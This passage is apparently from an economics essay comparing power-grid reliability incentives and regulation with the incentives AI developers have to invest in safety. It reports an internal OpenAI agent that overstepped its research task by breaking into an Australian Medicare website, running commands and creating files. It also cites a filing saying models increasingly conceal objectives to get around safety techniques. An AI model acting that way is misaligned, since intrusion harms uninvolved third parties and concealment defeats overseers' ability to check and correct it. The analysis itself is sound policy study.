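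Reserves cost money, because someone has to keep the plants ready or put off their maintenance. Call this cost *s* per megawatt scheduled, let *v* be the value of lost load, and let H(x) be the probability that the available share falls below x. Each megawatt of demand is then worth, on average,

[1 − H(1/(1 + *r*))] × *v* − *s* × (1 + *r*).

The first part is the chance that the grid survives times the value of the power, and the second is the cost of the scheduled plants. When there are plenty of plants, the best reserve ratio is the one at which a little more reserve would cost exactly as much as it saves:

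h(1/(1 + *r*)) × *v* ÷ (1 + *r*)² = *s*,

where h is the probability density of the available share. It measures how likely the grid is to end up right at the edge of collapse, the only place where slightly more reserve changes the outcome.

On a tight day the operator cannot have all the reserve it wants. Suppose the grid has 50,000 MW of plants and the best reserve ratio is 12% in normal conditions, with 4% as the least worth tolerating. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

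| Demand | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Up to about 44,600 MW | Serve everyone and hold 12% in reserve |
| About 44,600 to 48,100 MW | Serve everyone and let the reserve shrink towards 4% |
| Above about 48,100 MW | Disconnect customers to keep the reserve at 4% |

If demand reaches 49,000 MW, the operator should disconnect about 900 MW of customers even though it has enough plants to serve them all. Serving them would leave a reserve of about 2%, and one large breakdown could then black out everyone.

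### Why voluntary reserves are too low

If lost load is valued at $20,000 per megawatt-hour, an hour of collapse on the earlier grid with 40,000 MW of demand costs customers $800 million. Suppose 400 MW of extra reserve costs $4,000 for the hour and lowers the chance of collapse by one in 100,000. The reserve prevents $8,000 of expected losses, so it is worth having.

For a retail supplier with 1% of the customers, paying for its 4 MW share costs $40 and prevents $80 of expected losses. Its own customers get only 80 cents of that benefit, and the rest goes to other suppliers' customers. Even if the collapse lasted a full day, its customers would gain about $19, less than half the cost, while the grid as a whole would gain $1,920.

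In the model, every supplier assumes it cannot affect the grid's reliability and contributes nothing to it. The grid then stays up only in hours when every scheduled plant works. If each of 200 plants had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, at least one would fail in about 18% of hours.

No real grid would operate that way. Neighbouring utilities shared reserves before restructuring, when they were large and few and could charge the cost to their customers. But even a supplier that ignores 99% of the benefit of reserves, rather than all of it, will buy too few. Joskow and Tirole conclude that the system operator has to buy the reserves itself and charge for them, or require each supplier to buy them in proportion to its customers' demand.

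### The knife edge

A reserve requirement sets how much reserve the operator holds, but not the price it pays. When the grid is tight but the operator has not yet disconnected anyone, the supply of power and reserves is a fixed number of megawatts. If no customers respond to prices, demand is fixed too, so supply and demand do not determine a price.

Suppose 50,000 MW of plants can run, demand is 46,000 MW, and keeping a plant ready costs $10 per megawatt. If the operator requires a reserve of 8.6% of demand, it needs 49,956 MW in total, which leaves 44 MW without a buyer, and competition pushes the price down to about $11. If it requires 8.8%, it needs 50,048 MW, which is 48 MW more than is available, and the price can jump to about $18,400. The chance of collapse is practically the same in both cases.

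Joskow and Tirole call this a "knife edge" problem. An operator can eliminate the revenue that pays for new plants by relaxing its requirement very slightly, and it may have sensible reasons to do so. Water stored behind a dam can produce power almost instantly, while a fossil-fuel plant may need nine minutes, so an operator with plenty of hydropower may not worry about a small shortfall. An investor deciding whether to build a plant cannot predict such judgments over 30 years.

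The operator could instead calculate how much an extra megawatt reduces the expected cost of collapse and set the price at that amount. William Hogan's reserve demand curve works much this way. It removes the sudden jump, but someone still has to estimate the chance of collapse.

### Free riding among retail suppliers

People often also defend long-run capacity requirements by calling reliability a public good. That argument is weaker because the grid survives an ordinary shortage. Suppliers can free ride on one another in a shortage only because the operator disconnects neighbourhoods without regard to who supplies them, a practice that could change.

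Random disconnection also distorts retail prices, according to Joskow and Tirole. A supplier that expects blackouts can charge a lower price all year, because it will not have to buy power in the most expensive hours. The lower price encourages people to use more power at the peak, which makes blackouts more likely. If suppliers in the same market expect no blackouts, they charge more, and the higher price helps prevent blackouts.

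Regulators could start by fining suppliers when smart-meter records show that they bought too little to cover their customers' demand. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that an operator might eventually disconnect only those suppliers' customers during a shortage. A supplier could then buy less capacity and charge less, accepting the risk that its customers would be disconnected. Letting suppliers act on their own forecasts could also settle disagreements between regulators and system operators about, for example, how much an efficiency program will reduce peak demand.

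Selectively disconnecting the customers of suppliers that fall short is probably many years away. System operators balance a grid by watching voltage and frequency, which reveal an imbalance but not which supplier caused it. Fines are possible sooner, but a small supplier can go bankrupt instead of paying, as happened in Texas with much larger debts. Disconnection avoids that problem because it affects customers directly, which gives them a reason to care how well their supplier has prepared. However, it would be hard to carry out during a deadly freeze, and suppliers who expected the government to step in would go back to buying too little.

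Better metering can thus turn some of the capacity problem into a private choice, but it cannot do the same for network collapse, because the grid cannot fail for one supplier's customers and keep running for their neighbors.

### Ohio, August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a medium-sized power plant belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy shut down unexpectedly. FirstEnergy had not properly trimmed the trees near its transmission lines. A line touched a tree and switched off, the current moved to other lines, and some of those overloaded and switched off too. An alarm that should have warned the operators did not sound, and they had too little training to recognise the danger without it. The area was also short of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that keeps up the voltage.

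By late afternoon only cutting power to a large part of Cleveland could have stabilised the area, and nobody did it. Shortly after four o'clock the failure spread to Detroit and Toronto and then to Pennsylvania and New York. Over 50 million people lost power. More than 60,000 MW of generating capacity shut down within minutes, including most of the plants in New York, although New York had more than enough capacity to meet its own demand. Restoring power took up to two days in most places, and Ontario had intermittent blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Nearly 100 people died in New York City alone.

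No reserve margin in New York would have prevented the 2003 blackout. The cheapest protection was tree trimming in Ohio, but FirstEnergy would have paid for all of it while New Yorkers received much of the benefit. The operators near Cleveland faced a more severe version of this problem, since protecting people hundreds of miles away would have meant blacking out their own customers.

Responsibility was also divided among organisations. The official investigation found that utilities had not told their neighbours about the trouble and that two of the organisations overseeing the grid had no agreed procedure for a fault near their common border. Six weeks later Italy's entire grid collapsed, and power took about 20 hours to return.

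### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Excessive voltage caused the collapse of April 28, 2025. There was again no shortage of power plants, and Spain was exporting electricity that day. Some generators hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. As the voltage rose, protective equipment disconnected several plants. That left fewer to hold it down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Just after 12:33 p.m., less than a minute after the first large plants dropped out, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Electricity was not fully restored until early the next morning.

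The official investigation by Europe's grid operators found that a cascade of excessive voltage had caused the blackout, the first of its kind in Europe. An earlier Spanish government inquiry concluded that the system operator had scheduled too few plants capable of controlling voltage, and that some of the scheduled plants, which were paid for this service, had absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The operator and the plant owners blamed each other.

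Voltage control, like operating reserves, benefits everyone on the network whether or not they contribute to it. Spain already required plants to provide it and paid them for it. The government's findings suggest that someone also needed to check, before an emergency, that the plants would do what they were paid to do.

### From peer pressure to law

American utilities wrote their own reliability rules for decades. After a 1965 blackout in the Northeast lasted about 13 hours, Congress considered giving federal regulators authority over reliability. Utilities opposed the bill and in 1968 set up their own council, which later became NERC. The council published voluntary criteria and relied on peer pressure to get companies to follow them.

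Rick Sergel, a later president of NERC, defended self-regulation by arguing that an interconnected grid is only as strong as its weakest link, so every owner wants its neighbours to be careful. That is true, but an owner who wants its neighbours to trim their trees may still neglect its own.

Restructuring made the voluntary system harder to sustain. In 1998 a federal task force called the system "clearly unsustainable", reporting that it had worked while utilities could recover the cost of reliability from their customers and that competition had removed this assurance in parts of the country. NERC and much of the industry had come to agree that the rules should be compulsory, and several bills in Congress included language they had drafted, but none passed. Competition weakened the arrangement that had partly contained the problem, but it did not create the problem, since the 1965 blackout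 happened under regulated monopolies.

The 2003 blackout changed the politics of reliability standards. Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules, which contributed directly to the collapse, and that NERC had "no structural independence" from the industry and no power to enforce its rules. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave FERC authority to certify one organisation to write and enforce mandatory standards, and FERC chose NERC in July 2006.

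### Writing and enforcing a standard

Any member of NERC can ask for a new standard. If a committee of industry representatives finds the idea worthwhile, it arranges for a draft, which then needs two-thirds of the weighted vote from more than 400 registered voters, grouped into ten segments of the industry. An approved draft goes to NERC's board and then to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but cannot rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem.

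FERC has used that power often. In 2007, it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 proposed standards and ordered changes to 56 of those 83, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). By March 2016, FERC had issued 819 instructions.

The standards are often mundane. One requires transmission line owners to manage the trees and other plants near their lines, and others cover operators' training and communications. Six regional bodies check compliance through audits and spot checks, and companies also report their own violations. For years the rules applied to 1,200 to 1,400 companies and other organisations, but the number recently passed 1,800 as regulators brought in more owners of wind and solar farms.

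A company that breaks a standard usually settles with its regional body, and NERC files the penalty with FERC, which has 30 days to decide whether to review it. The maximum penalty in 2025 was about $1.58 million per violation per day. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million.

Penalties of that size cannot make a company bear the full cost of a collapse, since $25 million is at most 0.6% of the estimated American losses in 2003. But like the Texas weatherization rules, a mandatory standard works even in years without a collapse, because an inspector can fine the owner of an overgrown line until it cuts the branches. The standard also binds every owner, so a careful company no longer has to compete with rivals that save money by neglecting the work.

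At first NERC audited every company, whatever its size, against all the standards that applied to it, and documented minor violations almost as thoroughly as serious ones. It later shifted its focus towards the violations that pose the greatest risk, and FERC let it drop dozens of requirements that were redundant or did little for reliability.

### What the law leaves out

The 2005 Act does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line, and it does not cover resource adequacy. Those decisions stay with states and system operators. The Act also excludes local distribution, the source of most outage time. NERC has no authority over gas wells either, although gas plants cannot run without the fuel they supply.

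These limits follow the economics fairly closely. The Act makes rules compulsory for operational security, where the case for treating reliability as a public good is strongest. It leaves the amount of capacity, where that case is more open to dispute, to markets and state regulators. FERC can still require better protection of existing plants. When some companies objected that NERC could not make them install freeze protection, FERC answered that insulating a plant does not add capacity.

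NERC started work on cold-weather rules after the 2011 blackouts in Texas but stopped when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority and judged voluntary guidelines sufficient. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. A survey later found that a third of generator owners and operators still had no winterization provisions in 2019. NERC did not submit its first mandatory cold-weather standards until June 2021, four months after Winter Storm Uri and at about the time Texas was adopting its own weatherization rules.

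FERC approved further cold-weather rules in 2023 but refused to settle how generator owners would recover the cost of complying, saying that was a matter for other proceedings. A regulated utility can ask its state commission for higher rates, but a competing generator depends on market prices rising, which is more likely when its rivals have to spend the money too.

### Should the industry write the rules?

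Macey, Welton and Wiseman, in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that the conditions that justified this form of self-regulation no longer hold. They say an industry can be trusted to regulate itself if it knows far more than the government, its members have reason to police one another, and its interests match the public's. Nuclear power is the usual example, since one meltdown could ruin every operator. The old electric utilities came reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Today's industry includes competing generators, retail suppliers, and wind and solar developers whom the older utilities often see as a threat.

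Macey and colleagues' most specific complaint is about voting. A utility that owns power plants, transmission lines and a retail business can vote in all three segments. It also influences some of the regional organisations that vote, so by their count major utilities have a voice in up to five of the ten segments. A wind developer typically votes in one. Electricity users had only eight registered voters, in two segments that count for less because they are so small. Since a standard needs two-thirds support, the large utilities can in effect block it.

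They describe two consequences, delay and a bias towards older kinds of power plant. In 2010, standards took almost 22 months on average to pass through NERC's process, and three years after FERC's first orders NERC had dealt with only about 15% of the changes FERC wanted. They also argue that NERC has concentrated on keeping enough conventional generation available and neglected batteries, flexible demand and links between regions. FERC could push harder, but it is legally required to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

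First and Faugust, FERC lawyers writing in their own names, give a more favourable account. They say "due weight" has never meant a presumption that NERC is right, and that FERC expects a technical justification before it gives any weight. When industry voters seemed able to stall a standard that FERC had ordered, FERC made NERC change its procedures. Since 2011 NERC's board has been able to step in if the vote fails to produce a response to FERC's order. Some people outside the utilities also support keeping the industry involved. In 2010 John Anderson, who led a group representing large industrial customers, told FERC that the agency could never match the industry's depth of expertise.

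One recent dispute supports part of each account. FERC had ordered a standard requiring wind and solar farms to stay connected during brief disturbances on the grid. NERC's voters rejected the draft several times because some existing equipment could comply only at prohibitive cost. In 2024 the board used its special powers for the first time and called a technical conference, and a revised draft then passed. The episode shows that voters can delay a standard and that the board can use its special powers to move it forward. It does not fit the charge of favouring older plants especially well, since the cost would have fallen on owners of wind and solar farms.

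The critics have a stronger case about speed. The override existed for 13 years before the board used it, and the cold-weather rules came only after a catastrophe. Industry expertise did not help with the cold-weather rules, because the industry already knew from 1989 and 2011 that plants could freeze.

### Whether mandatory rules worked

No collapse on the scale of 2003 has happened in North America since the standards became mandatory. First and Faugust leave open whether the standards are the reason or the country has had "sheer luck". Collapses were also rare before then, with the best-known ones in 1965, 1977, 1996 and 2003, roughly one a decade. In the twenty years after the Act, two major cascading outages occurred, in Florida in 2008 and in Arizona and southern California in 2011. The 2011 outage cut off about 2 million customers, compared with more than 7 million in 2003. These events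 are far too few to establish a trend.

The record on trees is more informative, because branches touch power lines far more often than grids collapse. Trees helped to cause several major blackouts before 2003, but no outage they caused since the Act has cascaded. The worst, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and affected only two neighbouring utilities' systems. A successful rule would produce this record, although some utilities would surely have cut back their trees after 2003 without being told to.

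Operators' awareness of grid conditions has improved less clearly. One of the main failures in the 2003 blackout was that people did not know the state of their own system, and this happened again in the 2008 and 2011 blackouts. In the 2008 Florida blackout, an engineer had switched off two levels of protective equipment without telling the control room.

Texas in 2021 is a more encouraging case. ERCOT's operators, who work under NERC's standards, disconnected millions of people in time to save the grid, a step nobody took in Cleveland before the 2003 blackout. The standards helped operators prevent a collapse, but they did not yet require anyone to keep power plants from freezing, as many did that week.

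## What customers and liability make AI developers pay for

Mandatory grid standards address losses that aren't reflected in anyone's electricity bill. Frontier AI developers may already have enough reason to prevent some of the harm their models could do, either because customers pay them to prevent it or because a court could make them pay for the damage.

### Prices without a cap

Price caps are one cause of missing money in electricity, but no regulator caps AI prices. A business that loses money whenever its AI model makes a mistake can pay more for a dependable one or move to another supplier. The provider keeps the extra revenue, so it has a reason to spend on making its model more dependable.

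AI services run short of capacity, as power grids do, because a data centre can handle only so many requests at once. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that a provider short of capacity has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing capacity elsewhere. Each of these costs the provider money immediately, and it is still free to raise its price. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee, like households on a fixed electricity rate, have no reason to use less at busy hours. But the provider can limit each subscriber separately, while an electricity system operator usually has to cut off a whole neighbourhood. Customers who pay for better service can therefore get it without a rival's customers sharing it for free.

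Developers also show little of the reluctance to build that worries electricity economists. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October 2026 filing before it sold shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing capacity. That is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### How buyers respond to reliability

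Outages are expensive for a provider that charges by use. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. Raising availability from 99% to 99.9% would prevent 79 hours of outage a year, worth about $600 million at that rate. The real gain would be smaller, since subscribers still pay during an outage and many customers can delay their requests by an hour. Even a tenth of the $600 million would buy a lot of backup equipment.

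Some evidence suggests that buyers react to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. Users disliked several of its releases, while a new OpenAI model impressed them. He also mentions data-retention problems with one model and a possible summer dip. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers and warned that it "could be fleeting".

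A single quarter at one company is weak evidence. It suggests that buyers can and do switch providers, but we can't use it to separate the effect of reliability from that of price, speed or model capability, or to estimate how many customers leave after an outage or how many mistakes they will tolerate from an AI agent.

Buyers can also reward only what they notice. Everyone notices an outage, but a wrong figure in an agent's report may surface months later or never. A large customer can test several models on its own work before choosing one, but these tests reveal common mistakes and very few rare ones. Even developers may find it harder over time to judge how reliable their models are. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing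 their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result".

### A model of safety in the supply chain

Many businesses use AI to serve their own customers, and they suffer when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a model with one AI provider and several competing firms to work out how much safety such businesses would buy.

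Suppose the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider pays nothing directly. Both can reduce such accidents through extra safety training. The provider decides first how much training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, adds training of its own, and decides how much to sell. The agency's cost for each unit it sells is

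c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider has trained on and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the agency's work less well than the agency's own data. β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, and *a* is every other cost. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of data halves the accident cost.

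The agency has a target for the total,

target = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of a unit of data and *A* measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise. It buys whatever part of the target the provider has not supplied. Suppose the target is 100 units and ρ is one half. If the provider trains on 2,500 units, they are worth 50 to the agency, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider trains on 10,000 units, the agency adds nothing. Until the provider reaches that point, its training saves the agencies money but leaves their chatbots exactly as safe as before. Beyond it, the provider alone determines how safe they are.

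The provider pays for no accidents, but it still profits from safety because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and it can bargain for part of the added value. Suppose better training would save each of 20 agencies $10 million a year, and the provider can bargain for 40% of that. It collects $4 million from each agency, or $80 million in all. The provider will pay for the training if it costs $60 million but not if it costs $150 million, even though the agencies together would gain $200 million. They would be willing to pay more as a group, but each bargains alone, after the provider has spent the money. Power plant investors face a similar hold-up when a regulator can lower the price cap after the plant is built.

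The kind of fee also affects how much the provider invests in safety. A charge per use makes each sale more expensive for the agency and reduces its sales, so the agency resists the fee harder than it would a flat subscription. The provider then gets a smaller share of the savings and invests less in safety.

### Competition among the customers

An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Part of its gain is their loss, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, with β equal to 1 and five agencies whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each wants about 53% more safety training than would maximise that combined profit. The extra training may not be excessive overall, because travellers benefit from lower prices. When Tsoy counts that benefit, the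 five agencies fall slightly short of the best level, and they would exceed it only if there were more than seven.

However, total safety can fall as the first few rivals enter and rise again when there are many. With more agencies, each one sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. Going from two agencies to ten, with the other numbers unchanged, cuts each one's target by about a third. When there are enough agencies, the provider makes up for this, because it collects fees from all of them and its return on training grows with their number.

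The model isn't based on data from real companies, and its percentages depend on the numbers chosen. The mechanism is still believable, and it means a developer can earn money from safety whenever someone who pays the developer would otherwise pay for an accident.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. It assumes that accidents grow in proportion to use and decline smoothly with training. It also assumes that every firm pays its own accident costs in full, that none goes bankrupt, and that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful or delays its release.

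Much of the cost of a safety margin comes from delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that holding back or restricting a model for more testing could harm its competitive position and customer relationships. Customers who pay for fewer mistakes may therefore still leave a provider that spends an extra three months testing for dangers they will never encounter.

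The model also captures little of the competition between providers. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding providers would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, as long as customers find it costly to switch. That argument treats a rival as another offer in a negotiation and leaves out any race to release first. But with free models that anyone can download and run, each agency does its own safety training, no provider collects fees from all of them, and total safety investment is generally lower.

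Harm to people outside these contracts does not affect the companies' decisions, because the companies do not pay for it. In another appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that fines do not cover and finds that the best level of safety for society is then usually higher, but not always. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so people use them more, and if training cannot remove most of the harm, the extra use can do more damage than the training prevents.

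### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

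The agent found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

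Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The costs of responding still fell on people who had bought nothing from OpenAI. Services Australia's staff had to confirm the weakness, repair it and search for further damage, and the government set up a taskforce and a review.

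Customer demand could hardly have prevented this. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not negotiate for safer agents or take its business elsewhere. OpenAI's paying customers were not using the agent, and a company choosing a chatbot has no reason to ask how the developer contains its experiments. A developer could have an excellent record with its customers and still run risky tests on other people's computers.

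It was also unclear whether OpenAI's breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. A company of its size could easily have paid for the damage, so the gap was in the rules that decide who pays.

### When the damage exceeds the company

Even with clear liability rules, companies would have too little financial reason to prevent very large disasters. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and one of its models could cause $5 trillion of damage. Better containment or more testing would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain to society is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion. The company's owners can lose no more than $500 billion, so if they cared only about money, they would spend at most $0.5 billion on the precaution.

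Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls a company in this position "judgment-proof", meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it owes. He gives two useful points of comparison. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. For the same company and the same precaution, the gains are:

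| Size of the damage | Most the owners can lose | Owners' gain | Society's gain | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| $16 trillion (pandemic, US cost) | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $16 billion | 3% |

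Liability can thus work quite well for damage up to the value of the company, provided the victims can prove their case. Beyond that, extra damage gives the owners no more reason to be careful. Suppose a month of testing costs $1 billion in lost sales but saves the owners only $0.5 billion. They would release the model without the testing, although it would have been worth $5 billion to everyone else.

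Larger companies have more to lose. Axios thought Anthropic might go public at more than $1 trillion, which would raise the share of the loss its owners bear in the $5 trillion case to 20%. The victims would collect much less than that, because most of such a valuation is expected future profit, which would probably vanish after a disaster. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, less than 3% of $5 trillion, and its computing suppliers would have claims too.

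A price cap weakens the incentive to prepare for extreme events, much as bankruptcy does by limiting the penalties for being unprepared. Under a $1,000 cap, the peaking plant earns $900 an hour above its fuel cost in a shortage, about 5% of the $19,900 it is worth. In both cases, the company has little financial reason to prepare for the events that justify the spending. This comparison is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither Tsoy nor the electricity economists make it.

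The comparison with electricity price caps breaks down in places. A regulator can raise a price cap, but raising a fine beyond $500 billion has no effect on a company that $500 billion would already bankrupt. Electricity customers would have willingly paid the high price to keep their power, whereas the victims of an AI disaster never agreed to a trade. The closest match in electricity is a Texas retail supplier with too little capital to cover its costs in a storm.

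### What liability law can add

Courts make AI companies pay for some kinds of harm. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The company has also promised, without a cap, to cover certain losses of other parties. Copyright owners are easy to identify and the law already protects them, so their claims are much simpler than those of people harmed by, say, a cyberattack in which a criminal used an AI model.

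Tsoy finds that if a regulator shifts part of an existing liability from business customers to their provider, the provider raises its fees and everyone invests as before. Liability for harm that nobody currently pays for raises safety investment when training can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise it can lower safety investment, because it reduces the profits available to everyone in the market.

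Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes without requiring victims to prove negligence, as the law already does for nuclear power. Victims would not have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. A bankrupt developer still couldn't compensate them, so he looks to insurers to cover the damages.

### Insurance and its exclusions

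Insurance could replace the missing market in extreme risk. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But the owners in the example would not want to buy insurance. A 0.1% yearly chance of $5 trillion in damage would cost an insurer an average of $5 billion a year, before expenses and profit. Without insurance, the same risk costs the owners an average of $0.5 billion a year, so they would be paying ten times as much to protect other people.

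Insurers are also reluctant to sell catastrophe cover. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophe. After the September 11 attacks, losses of $32.5 billion led insurers to restrict terrorism cover or stop selling it, and the government had to step in. Damage of $5 trillion would be about 150 times as large. Trout says that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for lawsuits over much smaller harms.

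Insurance cover for ordinary businesses that use AI is shrinking as well. In August 2026, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard, in which most policies did not mention AI and insurers and customers could end up disputing claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a proper market for AI insurance.

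These exclusions may make products more reliable, because a business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself has more reason to choose a dependable AI model. In Tsoy's model, this raises the accident cost *b*, and safety spending rises with it. But a small business may go bankrupt before it has paid the people it harmed.

Trout is more hopeful about insuring against AI catastrophes than the state of the market suggests. He works for a company that insures AI, although he finished the research before joining it. He argues that insurers, because they have money at stake, will do modelling and inspection that nobody else pays for. His argument does not depend on spreading losses among many customers, which he concedes works badly for rare disasters. An insurer that covers every house in a neighbourhood benefits from every fireproof wall, while each homeowner thinks mainly of their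 own house. In the early years of nuclear power, insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right, while a government estimate from the same period was 1 in 20,000.

Reactors changed slowly, however, so insurers could apply what they learned from one to the next for decades. AI models are cheaper to test than reactors, as Trout points out, but a new model may fail in ways its predecessor did not. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. The history of cyber insurance partly supports them. After some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written account of what went wrong could help someone sue.

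Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. The members would know the technology and have reason to watch one another. But five companies worth $500 billion each are together worth $2.5 trillion, half the damage in the example, and much of that value might disappear in the same disaster. A mutual could plausibly pay for a $50 billion accident and make its members more careful. If the damage were in the trillions, victims would mostly depend on the government.

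### Reputation and fear of regulation

Owners can lose a great deal without any court order, because customers may leave, staff may quit and governments may write harsher laws. OpenAI's breach shows that such losses can far exceed the direct harm. Its direct implications were "minor", but it led Australia to plan a dedicated AI regulator with significant penalties. Information Age also reports that the government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider criminal law reform. The options include an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. A developer that expects this response to a small accident has a strong reason to prevent larger ones.

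Developers do sometimes hold back. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. Earlier in the year it lost federal business because it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its founders will also keep control after the company goes public, so they could spend more on safety than outside shareholders would like. People who run AI companies have more than money at stake, since a disaster that hurt everyone would hurt them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

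This evidence strongly suggests that developers spend more than customers and courts force them to, though how much more is unclear. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic is indifferent to those risks, but those investors will soon own part of the company.

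Reputation has the same ceiling as liability, because the owners cannot lose more than the whole company. The $0.5 billion in the example already includes everything they could lose through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Fear of a scandal can make a developer behave as if the law were stricter than it is, but it gives the owners no reason to take the other $4.5 trillion of damage into account.

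Reputational pressure also depends on people finding out. Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found, 83 days after the event. A developer that never looked might have escaped the criticism. When punishment follows disclosure, a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason not to search too hard for them. Australia's plan to require rapid notification addresses the second problem, but only for incidents that a company has noticed.

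New rules rarely apply only to the company that provoked them, which further weakens fear of regulation as an incentive. Australia's planned standards would cover every frontier developer operating there. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the breach also brought closer scrutiny of approvals for data centres, which OpenAI's competitors also need.

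## Racing and shared disaster among AI developers

After one company's agent broke into a government website, Australia planned rules for every frontier developer. One company's accident can therefore hurt careful companies too. In electricity, a rolling blackout raises the value of a plant that still works, but a network collapse cuts that plant off with the rest. Joskow and Tirole compare the first case to mattress makers and the second to cattle farmers. The market will reward a developer for keeping a safety margin if a severe AI accident resembles a rolling blackout, but not if it resembles a network collapse.

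### Accidents that help rivals and accidents that hurt them

Customers already pay for protection against ordinary product failures, which resemble rolling blackouts. When one developer's service goes down or its coding agent starts deleting files, customers can switch to a competitor, whose working model becomes more valuable.

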